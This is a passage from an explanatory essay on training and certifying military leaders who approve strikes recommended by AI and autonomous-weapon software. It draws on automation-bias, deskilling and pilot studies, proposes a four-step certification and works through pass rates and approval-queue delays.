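Experiments that vary the training provide better evidence. In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested individuals and two-person crews on simulated flights with an automated aid. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the aid does not flag). Two-person crews did no better than individuals. In the launcher example, a lecture on automation bias might therefore save the farmer's lorry but not help anyone notice a launcher that the software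 had missed, and adding a second person at the same screen might not help either.

Experiencing automation failures during training seems to help more than being told about them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail, but this experience did not eliminate the risk of relying on wrong advice. The group was small and nobody's life was in danger, so the size of the effect in combat is unknown.

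Ordinary exercises may not include enough software errors to teach leaders to catch them. If software is wrong once in 200 recommendations and a leader sees 100 of them in an exercise, there is a 61% chance that all 100 will be correct. Instructors therefore have to insert mistakes deliberately. But if a quarter of the recommendations in training are wrong, leaders may become too suspicious and refuse good advice in combat. A sensible course would include some long runs of correct recommendations, and instructors would tell leaders the real error rate afterwards.

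### Do people lose the skills they hand to AI?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before they had worked with the AI and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

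A 2014 study of airline pilots suggests that thinking skills fade before manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A company commander who has relied on software for two years may likewise remember how to call for artillery but be slower to work out where the enemy is going.

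Rose makes a similar argument about planning. Staff officers build a mental picture of a battle by doing the laborious analysis, so a staff that skips this work may decide more slowly and less well when the plan fails. Officers could practise this analysis without filling in every spreadsheet by hand. For example, they could plan one exercise in four without AI, or draft their own outline before looking at the software's version. Both would slow planning somewhat during training, when delay does the least harm.

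### How could a military certify a leader?

Armed forces already license people to make dangerous decisions. Controllers who direct air strikes from the ground have to qualify, then practise regularly and pass further evaluations to stay qualified. The Royal Navy's submarine command course, known as Perisher, tests judgement more severely, and officers who fail it don't return to submarines. During the course, officers command a submarine in simulated attacks at sea while an experienced instructor watches, ready to intervene if they endanger the boat.

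An army could certify front-line leaders to supervise autonomous weapons in four steps.

1. **Recommendations.** The leader judges a series of recommended strikes in a simulator, under realistic time limits. Some are wrong, and the leader loses marks for refusing good ones as well as for approving bad ones.
2. **Limits.** The leader writes the limits for a mission, and examiners look for harmful actions that they still allow.
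3. **Field exercise.** The leader commands real drones against a free-playing opponent, who jams the network at a bad moment.
4. **Limited authority.** The leader may first approve jamming, then attacks on enemy drones, and later strikes in open country. Strikes near buildings stay with a higher headquarters.

The first step could make it fairly easy to identify the worst decision-makers. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 captains approved wrong strikes 5% of the time, and the other ten approved them 55% of the time. Suppose each captain judges 20 recommendations that they should refuse, and passes with no more than four mistakes. A captain from the better group has a 99.7% chance of passing, and one from the worse group has a chance of about 0.2%.

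Proving that a captain is very good at refusing bad recommendations takes much longer than proving that one is poor at it. To be 95% confident that a captain wrongly approves fewer than 10% of bad recommendations, examiners would need 29 correct refusals in a row. For fewer than 1%, they would need about 300, the same number as for an AI agent. A test can therefore justify withholding authority from a few people more easily than it can justify giving somebody the authority to shell a village. These figures assume that captains judge as well in combat as they do in the test.

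The certificate should name the system and the kind of terrain, and should expire after a major software update. Somebody outside the leader's own brigade should award it, because a brigade commander who is short of approvers has a motive to pass everybody. The Army's main training centres could award it, but they would have to change. Rose notes that they do not grade units objectively and they adjust the opposing force so each unit can meet its training goals.

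Certification could also cause delay. If a company's only certified leader is killed, the company might have to send every request to brigade until a replacement arrives. Certifying deputies as well would reduce this problem, but it would require more instructors and simulator time.

### Training cannot create time

The strongest objection to relying on training is that it doesn't give anyone more time to decide. Even the best captain has only 40 seconds to respond to a missile that appears 40 seconds away. A well-trained approver who has to clear a target every 20 seconds still cannot investigate where its label came from. Training can even give false comfort if a government points to its supervisors' certification while making them work too fast to supervise.

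Practice can still make people faster, and small time savings matter when the approver is almost always busy. In the earlier queueing example, the approver needed five minutes per request, and requests waited an average of 60 minutes for an answer when 11 arrived each hour. If training cut the decision to four minutes without adding mistakes, the average wait would fall to 15 minutes. But if the force responded by sending 14 requests an hour, the wait would return to 60 minutes. Commanders have to limit requests as well as train the person who decides them.

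Leaders can also make some decisions in advance. A captain who has rehearsed losing the network doesn't have to invent a plan when it happens, and one who has written good limits for an autonomous system has fewer decisions to make under fire. But even with both kinds of preparation, the planners at Minab would not have learned that the building was a school.
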